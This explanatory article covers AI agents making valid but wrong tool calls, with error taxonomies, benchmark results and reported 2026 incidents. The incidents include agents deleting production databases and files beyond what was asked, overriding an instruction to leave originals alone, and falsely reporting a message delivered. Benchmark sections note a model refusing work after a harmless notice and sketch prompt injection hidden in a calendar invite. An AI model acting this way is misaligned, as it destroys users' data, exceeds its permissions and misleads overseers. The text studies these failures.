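# Plausible but Wrong Tool Calls by AI Agents

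## What is a plausible but wrong tool call?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function, such as one that reads a calendar, sends an email, deletes a file or moves money. The model receives each tool's name, text description and list of arguments. In a tool call, the model outputs the name of one tool and values for its arguments, and surrounding software executes the call. A plausible but wrong tool call, or misrouting, is a valid call to an existing tool that fits the topic of the request but does not perform the operation needed. It is an unintended error on an ordinary request, and the software runs the call because it is valid.

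### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that turn this text into action. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent software puts it into a prompt for the model. If the model selects a tool, it outputs a small structured object with the tool's name and arguments. The software reads this object and runs the tool, which in business systems usually means sending a request to a web service. The result goes back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call, and this repeats until the task is finished.

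Software usually checks a model's proposed tool call before executing it. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which software validates each proposed call against the tool's schema, the formal statement of which arguments the tool takes and their types. This check catches a missing date, or text where a number belongs. But it doesn't compare the call with what the user asked for, so a well-formed call to the wrong tool passes.

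Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer wraps a service in an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools, and any compatible agent can request the list and call those tools. This has made tools easy to add. The project behind the standard reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and in the same announcement a Microsoft executive described going from dozens of integrations to thousands. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 124,267 distinct servers from 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tools from their source code.

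An agent's catalog (all the tools its system could offer it) can be large. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*, the tool definitions for a typical setup with five services, such as GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens, or word fragments, before the model does any work. Anthropic's search feature accepts up to 10,000 tools per request. With catalogs of that size, software first searches for tools that seem to match and shows the model only a shortlist.

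Many of these tools resemble one another. Tang and colleagues found 18 different tools for sending a Gmail message, including `send_via_gmail` and `gmail_send_email`, and at least one functional alternative for 98.5% of all tools. Picking one Gmail tool instead of another is mostly harmless, since both send the email. Problems arise when an agent confuses tools that act on the same kind of thing but do different things to it. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) compares tools by wording instead of function. Only 2.8% of the 2,766 tools it examined, on 195 working servers, had a near-duplicate description, and every such pair was within a single server. Near-duplicates therefore tend to come from one developer's product, which is also where functions that create, change and delete the same kind of thing appear together.

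### The dentist appointment

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) illustrates the error with the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM." An agent with four calendar tools, `search_events`, `update_event`, `create_event` and `delete_event`, should first call `search_events` to find the appointment and get its identifier, then call `update_event` with that identifier and the new time.

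Suppose the model instead calls `create_event` with the title "Dentist", tomorrow's date and 4 PM. All the arguments have the right type and sensible values. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) defines two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover problems such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, and execution errors cover problems such as a date in the wrong format or a failure of the underlying service. The `create_event` call triggers neither. The server adds the event and returns a result marked `isError: false`, so the model will probably tell the user that the appointment has moved. The calendar now has two dentist appointments, one at the old time and one at 4 PM.

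The specification recommends passing execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself, but here there is no error. The agent could still discover the duplicate by rereading the calendar, though nothing in the result prompts it to.

Suresh Babu and Iyer distinguish three properties that explain why `create_event` is tempting. A tool is relevant if its name or description relates to the request. It is executable if the agent already has everything the tool requires. And it advances the goal if it lies on a path of calls leading from the present state to the state the user wants. (They go on to build a filtering algorithm from these tests.)

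Let *s* be the set of things the agent has so far, *R* the set a tool requires, *E* the set it produces, and *g* the goal. The tool is executable when *R* ⊆ *s*. After the call, *s* becomes *s* ∪ *E*, and the task is complete when *g* ⊆ *s*. In the dentist example, *s* starts as {date, event description, new time} and *g* is {event updated}. Before the first call, the four tools compare as follows.

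| Tool | Relevant? | Executable now? | Advances the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | yes | yes | yes, it produces the identifier |
| `update_event` | yes | no, the identifier is missing | yes, after the search |
| `create_event` | yes | yes | no |
| `delete_event` | yes | no, the identifier is missing | no |

`create_event` passes the first two tests and fails the third. After the search has run, `delete_event` does the same, because the agent now has the identifier that deletion requires. Filtering by topic or by available inputs would then remove neither tool.

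The formal version has a gap. Since *s* only grows, an agent that calls `create_event`, notices its mistake and then searches and updates will finish with "event updated" in the set. The task is complete according to the formula, but the calendar still has an extra appointment. Showing that every call was right therefore requires checking what else the agent changed, as well as whether it reached the goal.

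### Neighbouring errors

Several other failures are easy to confuse with a plausible but wrong tool call. If the model calls `reschedule_event`, a tool that does not exist, the server returns an "unknown tool" error and the calendar does not change. If the model calls `update_event` on the right appointment but enters 4 AM, it has chosen the right tool but given it a wrong argument. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in which a user wanted jokes about food and GPT-3.5 called the correct joke function with the category "workplace".

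The agent might also use the right tool on the wrong object, for example by moving the dog's vet appointment instead of the one the user meant. Technically this too is a bad argument, because only the identifier is wrong, but it can be as serious as calling the wrong operation. Sending an email to the wrong recipient is the same kind of error.

A call can also be wrong because it is made too early or isn't needed. Calling `update_event` before the search, for example, is the right call at the wrong time, because the model doesn't have the event's identifier yet. It must either leave the field empty, which the schema check should catch, or invent an identifier, which will either fail or update some other event. Running the same search twice is unnecessary and wastes time and money, but it changes nothing, whereas running `create_event` twice adds a second event.

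The remaining two neighbours differ in their cause, and the call itself may look identical. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, separate mistakes in carrying out a benign plan from calls that an attacker induces and from violations of constraints that the agent recognizes. Take a call to `delete_event`:

- The model misreads "move" as "remove" and deletes the dentist appointment. This is misrouting.
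- Somebody has sent the user a calendar invitation with hidden text telling any AI that reads it to delete tomorrow's events, and the agent obeys. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
- The user has forbidden the agent to touch colleagues' meetings. The agent notes the rule in its reasoning and deletes a colleague's 4 PM meeting anyway, to free the slot. This is a deliberate violation.

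Li and colleagues classify such cases by root cause rather than surface behaviour. That seems right, since the remedies differ, but it makes cases harder to classify. An investigator often cannot identify the cause from a log of tool calls alone, and also needs to know what the model had read before the call and, if a record exists, how it reasoned.

### Where the borders blur

The definition assumes that each tool performs one operation, but some tools can perform many. The MCP specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, whose main argument is a command in the database language SQL. That command can read a table, change a row or delete everything. If an agent deletes a row it should have changed, the error could be classed as a wrong argument, because the agent called the right tool, or as a wrong operation, because of what happened to the data. The same ambiguity arises with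 a shell, a text interface that lets an agent give a computer almost any command, and with a calendar tool whose `action` argument accepts "create", "update" or "delete".

It makes more sense to define misrouting by the operation. Otherwise a developer could eliminate it by merging all tools into one, even though the user would still have two dentist appointments. The distinction also matters for software that inspects calls. The 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header so that intermediate systems can authorize a call without reading its body. That header distinguishes `update_event` from `delete_event`, but it is the same for every `execute_sql` call, whether the command reads or deletes.

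A second difficulty is that different tool calls can achieve the same goal. An agent could move the dentist appointment to 4 PM by deleting it and creating a new one. That does what the user wanted if the original entry had only a title and a time. If it also had notes, a reminder or other invitees, those may be lost, and the invitees may have received a cancellation. Whether `delete_event` was a wrong call then depends on details that the user never mentioned.

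Requests can also be vague about the operation. "Clear my afternoon" might mean declining the meetings, moving them or deleting them, and one cannot say which tool is wrong without knowing what the user meant. A milder version of this problem is deciding whether a call is needless. Suresh Babu and Iyer list `check_availability` as a distractor in the dentist task, meaning a visible tool that the task does not need, but a careful secretary might check whether 4 PM is free.

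### What error taxonomies call it

Researchers have published several classifications of tool-calling errors, and they disagree on whether choosing the wrong existing tool deserves a category of its own.

ToolScan, from the software company Salesforce, has no separate category for misrouting, in which a model calls a real tool that is wrong for the request. Kokane and colleagues tested 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, on 150 requests and sorted the errors into seven types: insufficient API calls, incorrect argument value, incorrect argument name, incorrect argument type, repeated API calls, incorrect function name and invalid format. (An API is the interface through which programs use a service; here each API function is a tool.) The "incorrect function name" type covers only names that the model invents.

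Choosing a similar but wrong function falls instead under "insufficient API calls", the most common error. Kokane and colleagues give two explanations for this error. Sometimes a model handles only part of the request. For example, GPT-4 looked up a film's details but never fetched the streaming platforms the user had also asked about. Other times, a model confuses similar functions and ignores a constraint, as when it picks `get_patent_with_title` for a request that needs a more specific patent search. The score for this error type therefore counts both agents that stopped early and agents that called the wrong function.

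A side experiment by Kokane and colleagues suggests that the second group is not negligible. They measured how similar the function names in each environment were by dividing the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across both. For instance, `patent_title` and `patent_title_date` share two of three words, so their similarity is 2/3. Accuracy was lower in environments with more similar names, and the effect was pronounced for "insufficient API calls". The evidence is weak because each environment had only ten requests, and it does not show what share of the errors were wrong choices.

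Bandlamudi and colleagues' taxonomy for REST APIs (the common kind of web interface in business software) has a separate class called "incorrect tool identification". In their example, the agent received a request to be notified of notes tagged "household" and called `putV2NotesById` instead of `getV2Notes`. By the usual convention, "get" reads data and "put" overwrites it, so the agent called a write tool when it needed a read tool. They gave the agent the ten tools whose descriptions were most similar to the one under test, and found this error in 3% of test cases with Mistral-Large and 1% with Llama-3.1-405B, both models from 2024. Wrong argument values were much more common, at 18% and 44%.

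Those low rates probably understate somewhat how often agents make this error. A language model wrote each test request from an API call already known to be correct, so the wording may point towards the correct tool. The error never appeared among the stilted requests that mostly listed parameters, but it appeared in 1% to 2% of the more natural ones. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if the wording helped.

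*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates selecting "an existing but unsuitable tool" from calling a tool that does not exist, giving each its own class. It also has two classes for argument errors and one for environment failures. The benchmark tests whether models notice and repair errors. GPT-4o generated many of these errors, so the proportion in each class doesn't indicate how common that class is in practice.

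Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and put all of these errors into a single cluster, tool invocation and parameter-level failures. They say the ToolScan and REST taxonomies overlap substantially, and they take such agreement between independent teams as support for their grouping. The two taxonomies do overlap on argument errors, but they differ on calls to the wrong existing tool, which one names as a separate error and the other counts as a missing call. The single cluster also combines calls to invented tools, which a server rejects, with misrouted calls, which it executes.

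Anthropic's developer guide *Troubleshooting tool use* lists choosing the wrong tool as a separate symptom, "Claude calls tool A when you wanted tool B", and gives ambiguous tool descriptions as the likely cause.

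## What damage have wrong operations by AI agents done?

In 2026 several people reported that an AI agent had destroyed their data during ordinary work. Four of these cases have enough public detail to compare the operation the agent ran with the one the request needed. Some agents ran the wrong operation, such as deleting instead of editing. Others ran the right operation on the wrong object, or took a step that no part of the request called for.

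### Two deleted databases

In April, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database, the one its customers were using. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the agent was troubleshooting a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It found a mismatch in the login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a database volume, the storage that holds a database. It should have corrected the credentials or asked for help. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, during which rental companies could not access customer records and bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, said that three months of reservations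 were gone. Mallett writes that PocketOS got its data back two days later, although Cross says the agent had deleted the backups too.

Nobody had asked for a deletion, so this is unrequested initiative. If the agent considered its rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission and went ahead anyway, it also committed a deliberate violation, which is worse than an honest error. The public evidence doesn't show whether it did. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote "you never asked me to delete anything". But a model generates such an explanation after the action, and it may not match how the model arrived at the action.

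Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a Reddit post by a developer who was reworking a personal website with Claude Opus 5 in July. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma uses a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and then rebuilds by replaying the project's recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of an empty one, so Prisma emptied the live database.

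Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated set did not include them. A few minutes later the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other sources, and the developer had to rebuild and refill the site.

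This was the right operation on the wrong object. The command's name was also a poor guide to its effect, because a comparison normally changes nothing, but one argument made this one wipe data.

### Two sets of deleted files

In September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on a test copy of a project and told it, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The agent then deleted 48,218 files from the live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The article attributes this to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, so that a path inside a copy can end in the original files. To keep its changes inside the copy, the agent needed to check where the folders led. The deletion also removed the local Git history, the record of the project's earlier versions. The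 article does not mention any recovery.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the databases, because the developer's Reddit post is no longer online and nobody has independently verified the account. If the job involved deleting files in the copy, the agent ran the right operation on the wrong object. Otherwise, both the operation and the object were wrong.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. The agent instead deleted his entire current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions of his files.

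On the known facts, Claude ran the wrong operation on files unrelated to the request. The agent may have misread the request, written a faulty script or decided to tidy up. Its apology, in which it blamed its "own carelessness", doesn't show which of these happened. Cross notes that neither the exact model nor how it reached Baude's files is public.

### A deletion without an agent

A fifth story from 2026 spread widely and appears to be false. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated a claim from unnamed sources that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated AI's role as disputed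 the day the story first appeared.

The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, but the series had to be re-edited and its launch moved to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but its account comes from a named executive and an investigation, so the case doesn't belong among documented agent errors.

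Accounts of real incidents also contain mistakes. Mallett, for example, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, when it only supplied the model. Classifying an error depends heavily on details such as the exact request, which the press often gets from one upset person's post.

### Shells and databases, not long lists of tools

Most of these cases involve agents with a shell or direct access to a database, where a single tool can perform both harmless and disastrous operations. None of the accounts describes an agent confusing two similar tools in a large catalog, such as by calling `create_event` instead of `update_event`.

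In at least one case, an agent bulk-deleted hundreds of emails, according to work by Wang and colleagues cited in *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026). The agent's software had lost a safety instruction while compressing a long conversation to fit the model's input, so this error, too, did not come from confusing two tools.

Agents may confuse similar tools more often than the reported incidents suggest. Users probably miss many of these errors or correct them, and an error that wastes only a few minutes, such as adding a second dentist appointment to a calendar, is unlikely to be reported. But choosing a better tool from the list would not have prevented the best-documented losses. In the July incident, for example, the agent needed the command it ran.

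### Why incidents don't give an error rate

Public incidents can't show how often agents make wrong calls, because both the number of wrong calls and the total number of calls are unknown. People report errors that are damaging, strange or embarrassing, so the known cases are a small and unrepresentative part of all errors. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about data they have lost. Nobody outside the companies that run the agents knows the total number of calls.

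Larger collections of incidents still don't show how often agents make harmful errors, because the rate also depends on how many calls the agents made. Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If those were all the harmful errors in a million calls, the rate would be about one in 5,300. If they were all the harmful errors in ten billion calls, it would be about one in 53 million.

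For the same reason, incidents can't be used to rank products. All four cases above involve Anthropic's models. This might be because these models make more destructive errors, because more people give them access to real systems, or because journalists now look for stories about them. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how many comparable tasks each company's models carry out.

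### Error rates on coding tasks

In a controlled test, researchers can count and inspect every run, including those in which nothing dramatic happened. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks. Each task gives the agent a request and a small software project in a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands have real effects on files but can't harm anything outside. Software then checks the agent's commands and the changed files against a list of unsafe actions for that task and against general rules, such as a ban on destructive changes to the file system. A language model looks for harms that these checks miss, but it can't overturn their results.

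The tasks come in three scenarios. In the first, an attacker has hidden instructions in the project's files, so this scenario does not concern honest errors. The risky-shortcut scenario has no attacker. The agent can fulfil a reasonable request safely or in a dangerous way, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the ignored-warning scenario, the request is also reasonable, but a note or setting in the project indicates that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. A database reset can be routine during development but catastrophic in production, so the agent has to find out which environment it is working in.

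The table gives the share of runs with a safety violation. Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent harmlessly failed the task or refused it without good reason, so that a model can't look safe by doing nothing.

| Scenario | Tasks | Mean of 13 models | Lowest (Claude Opus 4.6) | Highest (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack | 289 | 70.1% | 43.7% | 84.3% |
| Risky shortcut | 186 | 68.3% | 60.2% | 75.9% |
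| Ignored warning | 241 | 82.5% | 63.1% | 91.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, had the lowest overall violation rate, at 54.7%. That rate includes the attacks, which Opus resisted better than the other models. It did worse without an attacker, and in the risky-shortcut scenario its violation rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

These percentages exclude runs in which the agent failed harmlessly or refused needlessly, which made up 14.5% of all runs for Opus 4.6. Its violation rate of 54.7% in the remaining 85.5% is equivalent to about 47% of all runs. It completed another 31% of all runs safely and refused about 8% for good reason.

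These rates are best read as the chance that an agent goes wrong when a dangerous option is close at hand. Hu and colleagues built every task around a hazard and kept only tasks in which the unsafe outcome was possible and detectable. The rates are far higher than a company would tolerate in daily use, but most real requests contain no such hazard. Violations also include recommending an unsafe action, so a violation doesn't always mean a loss. Even for tasks like these, the rates are high, and they don't depend much on the software that runs the agent. On a subset of 100 tasks, the mean rate was between 67.8% and 70.5% with three different programs.

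Hu and colleagues also labelled the causes of harmful runs. The agent had misunderstood the task in 47.7% of them, followed an attacker's instructions in 25.4%, and went along with a harmful operation in 25.1%. These shares cover all three scenarios, so misunderstanding presumably accounts for more than half of the violations where there was no attacker. The labels do not distinguish a wrong operation from the right operation on the wrong object.

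Some agents recognized the danger only after causing harm, as in the July incident. Opus 4.6 did this in 9.0% of its harmful runs, the highest share of any model. More capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed or refused needlessly about half as often as the older DeepSeek-V3, but its violation rate was higher (79.6% against 72.4%). An agent that gets further into a task has more opportunities to do damage. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5, the model in the July incident, so the rates for its current models may differ.

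### Error rates on office tasks

ClawsBench tests agents on tasks such as handling email and calendars. Li and colleagues built imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive that respond like the real services. They ran six models on 44 tasks, five times each, with different agent programs and instructions, totaling 7,224 runs. Software compared the contents of the services before and after each run, so it could also detect changes that the agent never mentioned.

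Twenty of the tasks measure whether the agent gets ordinary work done, and the other 24 test safety, with scores from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and a negative score means the agent took a harmful action, such as deleting protected emails or sending confidential data to an outsider. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and took harmful actions in 7% to 33% of the safety runs.

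This range can't be compared directly with the SABER rates, because ClawsBench counts a run as safe even if the agent achieved nothing. The test ran all six models on an agent program called OpenClaw. Without instructions on how to use the services, models on OpenClaw did harm in 0% to 4% of safety runs, but they completed only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks. With full instructions, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of harm, 7%, partly because it sometimes refused to work at all after reading a harmless notice that authentication was off. The estimates are also imprecise. The rate for Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw was 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 40%.

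As in SABER, the tasks are designed to provoke violations, and some contain instructions planted by an attacker, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of how often agents make honest mistakes. The individual failures do show what wrong operations look like in office software. When a user asked for sensitive files to be locked down, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose, applying the right operation to the wrong object. When GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 couldn't find a Slack channel, they posted the message to Slack's built-in bot instead and reported that it had reached the intended recipient.

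In the case closest to misrouting, Opus 4.6 was asked to do a one-time cleanup of a mailbox and created more than 23 permanent Gmail filters, which keep sorting new mail after the cleanup.

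## Why do some wrong calls cost far more than others?

A user can remove unwanted Gmail filters in a few minutes, but the loss of the PocketOS database disrupted rental companies for more than a day. The difference in harm depends mostly on whether anyone can undo a call's effect and how far beyond the user it reaches.

### Four kinds of effect

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office assistant and online shop, and gave every tool one of four labels based on what a call does to the world.

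| Effect | What the call does | Office tools | Shop tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Estimate delivery |
| Read | Looks at stored data without changing it | Find events, list emails | Search products, look up an order |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Create or move an event | Add to cart, change the delivery address |
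| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Delete an event, send an email | Place, cancel or refund an order |

In the dentist example, `search_events` is a read tool, `create_event` and `update_event` are write tools, and `delete_event` is destructive.

Kovalenko and Redchych classify tool calls as write or destructive by their consequences rather than their mechanism. Sending an email technically only adds a message to a mailbox, but deleting the sender's copy changes nothing for recipients who have already read it. Placing an order spends the user's money, even though it too only adds a record to a database.

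MCP classifies tools differently. Its tool annotations are optional labels that developers use to describe a tool's behaviour, and Model Context Protocol (2026) explains "destructive" as the opposite of "additive". The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# programmers likewise reserves the value "false" on the destructive label for tools that make "only additive updates". A developer can therefore honestly label an email tool non-destructive. Another annotation marks tools that deal with the outside world, but it applies to a harmless web search as well as an email. An application that asks for confirmation only before calls labelled destructive may thus let an agent email anybody without asking.

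A call is idempotent if making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. Both write tools and destructive tools can be idempotent or not, as four of Kovalenko and Redchych's examples show.

| | A repeat changes nothing more | A repeat does the thing again |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Move an event | Create an event |
| Destructive | Cancel an order | Send an email |

Idempotence doesn't indicate how bad a single wrong call is. Cancelling an order is idempotent because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but cancelling the wrong order still does harm. Idempotence matters when a connection fails and the agent can't tell whether its first attempt went through. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading models repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

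### Reversibility and reach

The destructive type includes actions as different as deleting one's own lunch reminder and paying a stranger. Two severity scales from security research make finer distinctions, both based on how reversible an action is and how far its effects reach.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's actions on a scale from L0 to L6. L0 means no harm, and L1 means that a safeguard blocked the harmful action. L2 to L4 depend on reversibility and reach. L5 covers actions that extend someone's privileges, such as sharing a file, which gives another person lasting access. L6 covers chains of increasingly harmful actions.

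*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses five tiers, H0 to H4, each with a numerical weight. H0 contains the calls that a task needs and has a weight of 0. The other tiers correspond to Owiredu-Ashley's middle levels as follows.

| | Affects only the user | Reaches someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it | L2; H1 (weight 1) | L4; H2 (weight 3) |
| Nobody can undo it | L3; H3 (weight 9) | L4; H4 (weight 27) |

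The scales rank two of these cases in opposite order. Suppose one agent invites a colleague to the wrong meeting but can cancel the invitation, and another permanently deletes a file that only its user needs. Owiredu-Ashley's scale ranks the invitation as worse, at L4 against L3, while Sharma and colleagues' scale ranks the deletion as worse, with a weight of 9 against 3. Neither order is a mistake, because the first scale gives priority to keeping errors from affecting people other than the user, and the second to avoiding permanent loss.

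They also differ on wrong reads. Owiredu-Ashley puts every read-only tool at L0, while Sharma and colleagues give an unneeded read a weight of 1.

Owiredu-Ashley's severity levels are a ranking. L4 is worse than L2, but not by any defined amount, so the levels can't be added, and a whole run gets the level of its worst action. Sharma and colleagues use weights that can be added. The weights triple from tier to tier, so one irreversible payment counts as much as 27 unneeded reads. The factor of three is a choice, and a factor of two or ten would keep the tiers in the same order.

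### One tool, several levels

A tool's level often depends on its arguments as well as its name. In Owiredu-Ashley's table of office tools, creating a calendar event is L2 if the event concerns only the user and L4 if the arguments include an outside participant. A mistaken event of the second kind puts an invitation in that person's inbox.

With other tools, the level depends on data that isn't in the call. Rescheduling takes an event's identifier and a new time, so the same arguments can have an L2 or an L4 effect, depending on who is already on the guest list. If the dentist's receptionist is a participant, moving the wrong appointment also disrupts the practice's schedule. Software that checks the call has to look up the event to determine the level.

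Whether an action can be undone also depends on the system behind the tool. Owiredu-Ashley rates adding text to a file as irreversible because the test environment's drive keeps no earlier versions, and notes that the same action would be reversible on a drive that does. William Baude could restore his lecture notes because his system kept earlier versions.

An undo function doesn't guarantee that a user can restore the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the user or agent must have permission to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the third condition even if the mail program offers to delete it.

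The experiments show that the timing of a reversal matters too. In one, an agent edited a file and another person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work, in all four versions of the test. In another, an agent created a database table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the new row. Reversing an error may therefore destroy more of other people's work after a day than after a minute.

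Even closing a browser tab can be harmless or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text field, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

Some effects can't be exactly reversed but can be compensated for, as when a refund makes up for a wrong purchase. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, actions that can be exactly reversed, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions that can't be reversed or compensated for. It also argues that once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, improving the model or its instructions can't avoid the harm. A better model makes fewer wrong calls, but it doesn't make a given wrong call less harmful. Reducing that harm requires changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel.

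Irreversible tools are common, though agents seem to use them rarely. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's customer traffic, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly read and edit files. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

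### Which deviations make a task fail

Severity scales rest on judgment. *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead examined records of agents at work. (This SABER is unrelated to Hu and colleagues' coding benchmark.) The study tested three models from 2025 on τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop.

Mutating actions, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, change the environment, while non-mutating actions only gather information. Mutating actions made up just 14% to 18% of all steps taken by the agents studied.

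In one clear illustration of misrouting, a customer wants to change a basic-economy flight, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent looks up the reservation and then cancels it, and the customer replies that they never wanted to cancel. If the agent had instead made an unnecessary second lookup, it would have done no harm.

To find where a failed run went wrong, Cuadron and colleagues compare it with a successful run of the same task. They find the earliest step at which the two differ and call the failed run's extra action there the decisive deviation. This doesn't prove that the action caused the failure, because later steps differ as well.

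Their statistical test uses a simpler measure. For each run they counted the mutating actions and took the difference from the number in the reference run, ignoring whether it was higher or lower. They call this distance *d*<sub>mut</sub>, and *d*<sub>non</sub> is the same distance for non-mutating actions. They then fitted a logistic regression, which relates both distances to the probability of success *p*:

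log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>mut</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>non</sub>

Each additional mutating deviation multiplies the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *e*<sup>*β*<sub>1</sub></sup>. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, *β*<sub>1</sub> was −3.32, so each additional deviation cut the odds by about 96%.

| Model and domain | Fall in odds per mutating deviation | Fall in odds per non-mutating deviation |
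|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 1% (not significant) |
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 55% | 2% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two domains and gives 92% for airline and 96% for retail, but its regression results have them as shown here.)

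How much a 96% fall in the odds lowers the probability of success depends on where the agent starts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.04 gives odds of 0.16, which is a probability of about 14%. An agent that starts at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, and the same deviation lowers its success rate to about 80%. The largest non-mutating effect, a 19% fall in the odds, would lower the 80% agent's success rate to about 76%.

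The gap between the two kinds of action is large in every row, but part of it comes from how τ-Bench grades runs. The benchmark mainly compares the final database with the expected one. An extra lookup can't change the database, but an extra refund does and so almost guarantees failure.

The regression also can't detect the most typical form of misrouting, in which an agent makes one change in place of another. In the dentist example, the reference run has one non-mutating call, `search_events`, and one mutating call, `update_event`. An agent that only calls `create_event` has also made one mutating call, so its mutating distance is zero, and its only measured deviation is the missing search. The large effects in the table therefore describe runs with too many or too few changes.

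There is less evidence for coding. Cuadron and colleagues did not run this regression on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They report only that reminding Qwen3-Thinking of its instructions before mutating steps raised its success rate from 42.6% to 45.1%.

The regression measures failed tasks, not the harm each failure causes. An agent that makes no booking and an agent that books the wrong flight both fail, but only the second leaves the customer with a ticket to cancel.

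### Comparing two agents by cost

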